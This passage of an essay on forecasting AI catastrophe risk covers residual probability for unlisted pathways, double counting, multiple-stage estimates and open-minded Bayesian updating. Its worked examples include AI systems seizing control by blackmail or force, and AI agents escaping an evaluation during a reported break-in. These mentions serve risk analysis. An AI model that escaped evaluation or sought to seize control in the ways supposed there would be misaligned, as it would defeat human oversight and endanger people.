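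The survey's 20% to 25% and the 23% for agent incidents match only by coincidence, since the survey concerns the end of humanity's prospects and the incidents mostly involve software vulnerabilities. The 0% comes from categories that researchers fitted to the incidents afterwards, and the 55% comes from lists that companies wrote for investors. A forecaster who writes broad categories in advance, and intends them to be complete, can reasonably expect a share between 0% and 55%.

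## Adding the residual to the total and revising it later

Surveys and counts mostly give the forecaster a residual share, but she wants a total. If a share s of the risk lies off her list, the listed pathways make up the remaining 1 − s. The listed sum is therefore (1 − s) times the total, and dividing both sides by 1 − s gives:

total = listed sum / (1 − residual share)

| Residual share | Residual probability | Total, with 6% listed |
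|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| 25% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

A forecaster who wants the residual to be a quarter of the total can easily add a quarter of the listed sum by mistake. If the listed sum is 6%, this adds 1.5%, which makes the total 7.5% and the residual only 20% of it. If the residual should be half of the total, the same mistake gives a total of 9% instead of 12%.

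If a forecaster can't decide between two estimates of the share of total risk that comes from unlisted outcomes, she should average the resulting totals rather than the shares. Suppose the listed outcomes sum to 6% and she finds shares of 10% and 90% equally plausible. The totals are 6.7% and 60%, which average about 33%. Averaging the shares first gives 50%, for a total of only 12%. The highest shares in her range can therefore contribute more to the average total than all the lower ones combined.

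### Counting the same risk twice

Dividing by 1 − s magnifies any error in the listed sum. Suppose the forecaster forgot her rule about events that fit two rows. She gave a 0.6% probability to AI systems seizing control with the help of human followers who release a pathogen, and she counted it in both of her top two rows. Her listed sum should be 5.4% instead of 6%. At a 25% share, the double-counted 0.6 points make the total 8% instead of 7.2%, an error of 0.8 points.

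A borrowed share can also include events that her rows already cover. The 2020 survey's mean of 25% is the share outside the five scenarios on its form. If two-fifths of that share were events on her list, such as a gradual handover of the economy, only 15% would lie outside her list and the total would be 7.1%. The survey's scenarios can also include events that her list leaves out. They covered any war that AI makes catastrophic, while her third row covers only one kind.

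Applying the formula to a total that somebody judged as a whole is the worst case of double counting. If an expert puts the risk from any AI cause at 9%, that figure already includes unlisted causes, so dividing it by 0.75 to get 12% counts them twice.

If the forecaster's listed outcomes sum to 6%, she puts the unlisted share of the total at 25%, and she separately judges the total to be 9%, the three figures can't all be right, because any two determine the third. Keeping the sum and the share gives a total of 8%. Keeping the sum and the total gives an unlisted share of 33%, and keeping the share and the total gives a listed sum of 6.75%. She should change whichever figure she trusts least.

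Adding the rows also assumes that each probability is the chance of that catastrophe happening first. If she instead judged each row as though the others couldn't happen, and the routes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 7.8%, slightly less than the 8% she gets by adding. That difference hardly matters, but with six rows of 20% each, adding would give 120% instead of the correct 74%.

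### Safeguards that nobody listed

A residual can only raise the total, and a critic may reasonably distrust a correction that always goes the same way. In *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on very unlikely disasters with enormous stakes, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) answer a similar objection, that extra uncertainty could just as well lower a risk. They accept this for estimates in general, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so nearly any mistake in it means the true risk is higher, while the reverse holds for an estimate close to 100%.

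A forecaster may have overlooked safeguards as well as dangers, so a listed sum of 6% shouldn't be raised just because it has more room to rise than to fall. At Browns Ferry, the operators saved the reactor with improvised measures that the risk study hadn't counted. An AI takeover might similarly fail because a rival company's systems detect it, or because technicians cut the power to a data centre in a way that no emergency plan mentions.

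Suppose that unlisted safeguards would stop one in five of the catastrophes on her list. The listed sum then falls from 6% to 4.8%, and the total at a 25% share is 4.8% / 0.75, or 6.4%. If q is the fraction that such safeguards stop:

total = listed sum × (1 − q) / (1 − residual share)

The two corrections cancel when q equals the residual share. If that share is 25%, unlisted safeguards would have to stop one in four listed catastrophes to bring the total back to 6%. The formula also assumes that these safeguards work equally well against unlisted catastrophes, so a q of 20% lowers the residual from 2% to 1.6%. If they work only against listed catastrophes, the residual stays at 2% and the total is 6.8%.

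She should use q only for safeguards she hasn't already allowed for. Her 2.5% for a takeover presumably reflects some belief that people would resist it, so subtracting for resistance again would also be double counting. Near misses are a natural source of evidence about q, because something prevented the disaster in each of them.

This correction matters most to people who expect a catastrophe. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gives probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to a shortened set of three premises, for a risk of 77% by 2070. Someone who puts 77% on listed routes can't have a residual share above 23%, but unlisted safeguards could remove any part of the 77%. According to a summary of Soares's replies to Carlsmith, most of his hope comes from some surprise that he hasn't thought of yet, which is also a residual but counts toward survival.

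### Long chains of premises

Soares thought his own 77% was a little too low, partly because he had reached it by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares worked, objects to this method in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as his example. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate for president and gave each a 50% chance, which comes to about 2% overall. When Yudkowsky was writing, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

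Yudkowsky blames three habits. People judge the later stages by the world they originally expected, even though the surprises leading to those stages should have changed their expectations. They forget that an outcome may not need every stage on the list. They also avoid probabilities close to 100%, so multiplying enough stages makes any outcome look unlikely. Ten stages at 80% each, for example, multiply to about 11%.

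A forecast needs a residual only if it neglects other routes to catastrophe. Soares gave some probability to catastrophes that break one of the premises, mainly cases in which developers accidentally release a dangerous system that nobody found attractive to use. Carlsmith suggested that people might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. A residual can cover both cases, but it doesn't correct stage probabilities that are too low.

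A dispute over a more recent estimate shows how hard the charge is to settle. A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog split extinction or loss of control through misaligned AI into five stages:

90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80% = 2.6%

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the same institute as Yudkowsky, accused the blogger of all three habits. The blogger had already replied to the general charge. He said he had judged each stage on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Both points are fair, but they don't address the routes his stages leave out. Harms names several such routes, including misuse by people, one rogue system among many safe ones, a gradual loss of human influence, and "unknown unknowns". The blogger had given misuse a separate 8%. If that doesn't overlap with his five stages, his figures imply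 a total risk of nearly 11%, about four times the product of the stages alone.

Multiplying the probabilities of stages is valid when each probability takes the earlier stages into account. Some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that calling the method a fallacy lets people dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that its best forecasters multiplied stages all the time.

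Splitting a risk into parts can also exaggerate it. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each year of a century, because 99% feels reasonable for a year so far away. Those estimates imply a 63% chance of extinction over the century. A forecaster who adds up pathways can make the same kind of error, since fifty pathways given 1% each without much thought total 50%.

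A chain may also lack a stage, which makes the product too high. Yudkowsky's post criticises an estimate by Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman had included an allowance for "other" things going wrong, which one reader thought was too large. Kaufman replied that he had since removed most of it, because discussion had made him more confident that his list was complete. Anyone who adds a residual for unlisted routes to a chain should therefore also allow for unlisted stages.

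### When the argument behind a number is wrong

Ord and colleagues are concerned with a different gap. A report that puts a disaster at one in a billion gives the probability on the condition that the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the overall probability. The total is about a thousand times the reported one in a billion, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

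An error rate of one in a thousand is probably too low for such reports. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on getting them right. A safety argument for an American particle collider used around 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. An error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give the argument a 0.3% chance of being wrong, more than a million times the limit it was meant to establish. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers noticed that the argument used the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for the fact that only survivors can observe it.

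Ord and colleagues say that the second term matters little when the reported probability is already moderately high, since it might move an estimate from 10% to 10.001%. That is true if the argument is nearly certain to be sound, but nobody can claim this for an AI forecast. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the reasoning behind the forecaster's five rows is badly wrong, in which case the listed sum should be 10% rather than 6%. Her corrected sum is 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 10%, or 7.2%, and with 25% of the total assigned to unlisted outcomes, the total is 9.6%. If the sum should instead be 3%, the corrected sum is 5.1% and the total is 6.8%, so at this level of risk, doubt about the argument can move the estimate up or down.

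A forecast can omit a pathway or get a listed probability wrong, and either error can occur without the other. They can also coincide, as in the 1954 hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a way that one ingredient, lithium-7, would add to the explosion's energy.

To avoid counting such omissions twice, the forecaster should define A as "my five probabilities are sound" and use only the residual share to account for outcomes missing from the list. She should skip the correction if her 6% already reflects her doubts about her own reasoning, as a degree of belief should. The correction is meant for figures that come directly from a calculation, such as multiplying the probabilities of several premises.

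### Naming a sixth pathway

Suppose the forecaster publishes her total of 8%, including 2% for the residual, and then learns of the danger that governments might switch off every copy of an AI model that hospitals and food distributors depend on.

Ordinary Bayesian updating can't add a new hypothesis, since it only redistributes probability among existing ones. Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed an additional rule, which they call open-minded Bayesianism. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) describes the new hypothesis as taking its probability from the catch-all, while the old hypotheses keep the same ratios to one another. A new pathway at 0.5% therefore takes that 0.5% from the residual, as a new option does on an open forecasting question.

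| | Before | New pathway at 0.5% | New pathway at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five original pathways | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| New pathway | – | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Residual | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Total risk | 8.0% | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| No catastrophe | 92.0% | 92.0% | 89.2% |

If she judges the new pathway at 3%, the old 2% residual must have been too small, because a part can't be more probable than the whole that contained it. She has to set a new residual, and in the last column she chooses 2% again. The new pathway and the residual then take up 5%, which leaves 95% for the entries that used to share 98%. Multiplying each of those by 95/98 keeps their ratios and gives a total of about 10.8%.

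Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this collision by leaving the catch-all's probability indefinite. The drawback, as Sterkenburg and de Heide point out, is that if the catch-all has no definite size, it is unclear whether taking a new hypothesis's probability from it limits that probability at all. A definite 2% is useful here because it can turn out to be wrong.

She can go wrong here by reapplying the formula for the total. If she adds the new 0.5% to her listed sum and divides the resulting 6.5% by 0.75 again, she gets 8.7%. Keeping the share at 25% raises the residual to almost 2.2%, even though she has just taken something out of it. There can be good reasons to raise the residual, but she should do so deliberately.

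### Changes that need a different rule

Some new descriptions only split a pathway that is already listed. In de Canson's example of the wrapped book, someone who learns that poems can be in prose or in verse has split a category they already had, whereas someone who learns that short stories exist has added one. If a colleague points out that AI systems could seize control by blackmail or by force of arms, the forecaster may split her top row in two. The two new rows must still add up to 2.5%, and the residual doesn't change.

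If researchers show that attackers can't shut down power and food supplies on that scale, she should delete the fourth row and spread its 0.5% across all the remaining entries in proportion, which lowers the total to about 7.5%. If she deletes the row only to shorten the list, she should add the whole 0.5% to the residual, which rises to 2.5%, and the total stays at 8%. People are likely to get this second case wrong because of pruning bias.

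The residual also shrinks as time passes, at a rate that depends on when she expects the danger. Suppose nothing has happened by the start of 2034, halfway through the fourteen years from 2027 to 2040. If she spread the 2% evenly over the period, about 1% is left. If she believes the danger doubles every two years, more than 1.8% is left, because she put most of the 2% in the later years.

### Reverse Bayesianism

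Economists studying choice reached a similar rule. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) ask how people's preferences should change when they discover possibilities they hadn't known about. In a later paper, they summarise the rule as preserving people's attitudes to risk and their beliefs about how likely the original events are relative to one another. The rule is called reverse Bayesianism because it keeps the ratios among the original probabilities when possibilities are added, while ordinary updating keeps the ratios among the remaining probabilities when possibilities are removed.

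Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the same ratios, and de Canson counts them among the defenders of reverse Bayesianism. In practice, their proposal differs from the basic version of reverse Bayesianism in where the new probability comes from. The basic version has no residual, so the forecaster would start with 6% on her five pathways and 94% on no catastrophe. A new pathway at 0.5% shrinks both in proportion and raises the total to almost 6.5%. One at 3% raises it to 8.8%. Every new pathway she discovers raises the total, and she could have predicted this before discovering any.

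Karni and Vierø (2016) later dealt with people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. Their model includes these people's beliefs about how likely such discoveries are, which amounts to putting a residual back in.

Keeping the ratios isn't always right. News that governments can switch off every copy of a model reveals a new danger, but it also makes an AI takeover easier to stop. The probability in the top row should therefore fall relative to the second, in which people release a pathogen. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow for a strong form of this, in which a discovery rules out something that people had thought possible. In milder cases, the forecaster can first assign a probability to the new pathway while keeping the old ratios, then use Bayes' theorem to revise the rows for whatever else she has learned. According to de Canson, several philosophers have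 found that the verdict on reverse Bayesianism depends on how one represents the discovery. The example supports them, because the ratios change only in the second step.

### Whether such a forecaster reaches the truth

Anyone who separates a new hypothesis from the catch-all must decide how much the existing evidence should count in its favor. In Wenmackers and Romeijn's example, a food inspector tests five dishes at a restaurant for salmonella. She expects 1% of dishes to test positive if the kitchen takes proper precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five test positive, a result with only about a 1 in 3,000 chance even if the kitchen is careless. She then thinks of a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result. If she starts with equal probabilities and counts the five results, the new hypothesis becomes 3,125 times as probable as a careless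 kitchen.

That seems right for the inspector, but the same procedure can fail badly. Sterkenburg and de Heide ask whether an open-minded forecaster's predictions settle on the true probabilities once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis. This is guaranteed for an ordinary Bayesian who starts with the true hypothesis on the list, and for an open-minded one if only a finite number of new hypotheses are ever added. If new hypotheses keep being added forever, every version of Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule can fail.

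The trouble comes when people write hypotheses to fit past data. Suppose a forecaster gives a 99% probability to a coin being fair, and it is fair. After ten tosses, someone proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly those ten results and will probably land heads next. The new hypothesis starts at only 1%, but the observed sequence has a probability of 1 under it and 1 in 1,024 under a fair coin, so counting the old tosses raises it to 91%. Later tosses will show that it is wrong, but by then someone may have proposed another that fits the longer record. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that such hypotheses can distort the predictions forever, even if each one starts with a smaller share of a limited catch-all. The philosopher John Earman had feared that late hypotheses would start with too little probability to compete, but Sterkenburg and de Heide think the greater danger is that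 they end up with too much.

They fix this by treating a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the old evidence exactly as well as the forecaster did. It therefore starts with whatever probability she sets aside for it, and gains more only by predicting later evidence well. With a limited catch-all, her predictions of the next outcome then converge on the true probabilities. It is still an open question whether her predictions about the whole future also converge.

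The drawback of this rule is that if the inspector gave contaminated strips a probability of one-third, it would still be one-third after the five positive results. A sixth positive dish would raise it to about 71% and a seventh to 93%. She can order two more dishes, but someone forecasting an AI catastrophe can't get more outcomes on demand. The guarantee also concerns an endless series of outcomes, and the forecaster will see at most one before 2041. It is more useful for questions about smaller AI incidents, which the forecaster can ask again every year.

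The warning about hypotheses made to fit the evidence still applies. After July's break-in at Hugging Face, anyone could write a pathway to catastrophe that begins with AI agents escaping from an evaluation. It would fit the incident perfectly because its author already knew what had happened, so a forecaster should give it only the probability she can justify on other grounds. If somebody had described the same pathway before July, the incident counts as some evidence for it.

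### Whether a discovery should raise the residual

Taking 0.5% out of the residual assumes the forecaster has learned nothing about what remains. One fewer pathway is left to find, which is a reason to lower the residual. But finding one also suggests her list was easier to extend than she thought. Dawid and his colleagues make the reverse argument about fruitless searches.

Which effect is stronger depends on how much more likely the discovery was if many pathways were missing than if few were. Suppose the forecaster thinks the unlisted pathways are equally likely to carry a total risk of 0.5% or 3.5%, so her residual is 2%. If she searches for a year and finds a pathway that carries 0.5%, the remaining risk is either zero or 3%.

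| Chance of finding a pathway, if little or much is missing | Residual after finding one | Total after finding one | Total after finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% or 55% | 1.65% | 8.15% | 7.85% |
| 33% or 67% | 2.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| 20% or 80% | 2.4% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

In the top row, the search was nearly as likely to succeed whether the list was missing a lot or a little, so the discovery mainly reduces the residual. In the bottom row, the discovery is strong evidence that the list is missing a lot, and the residual rises even after she takes 0.5% out of it. A pathway found after an afternoon of reading other people's lists is more like the bottom row, while one that a large team finds after two years of searching is probably closer to the top.

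In each row, the total is higher after a find than after a failed search, but the two average 8% because both outcomes were equally likely. She can use this to check the residual over time. If she finds ten new pathways one after another, judges each at 1%, and resets the residual to 2% every time, her total rises from 8% to about 17%. A forecaster who expects to keep resetting the residual this way should raise it now.
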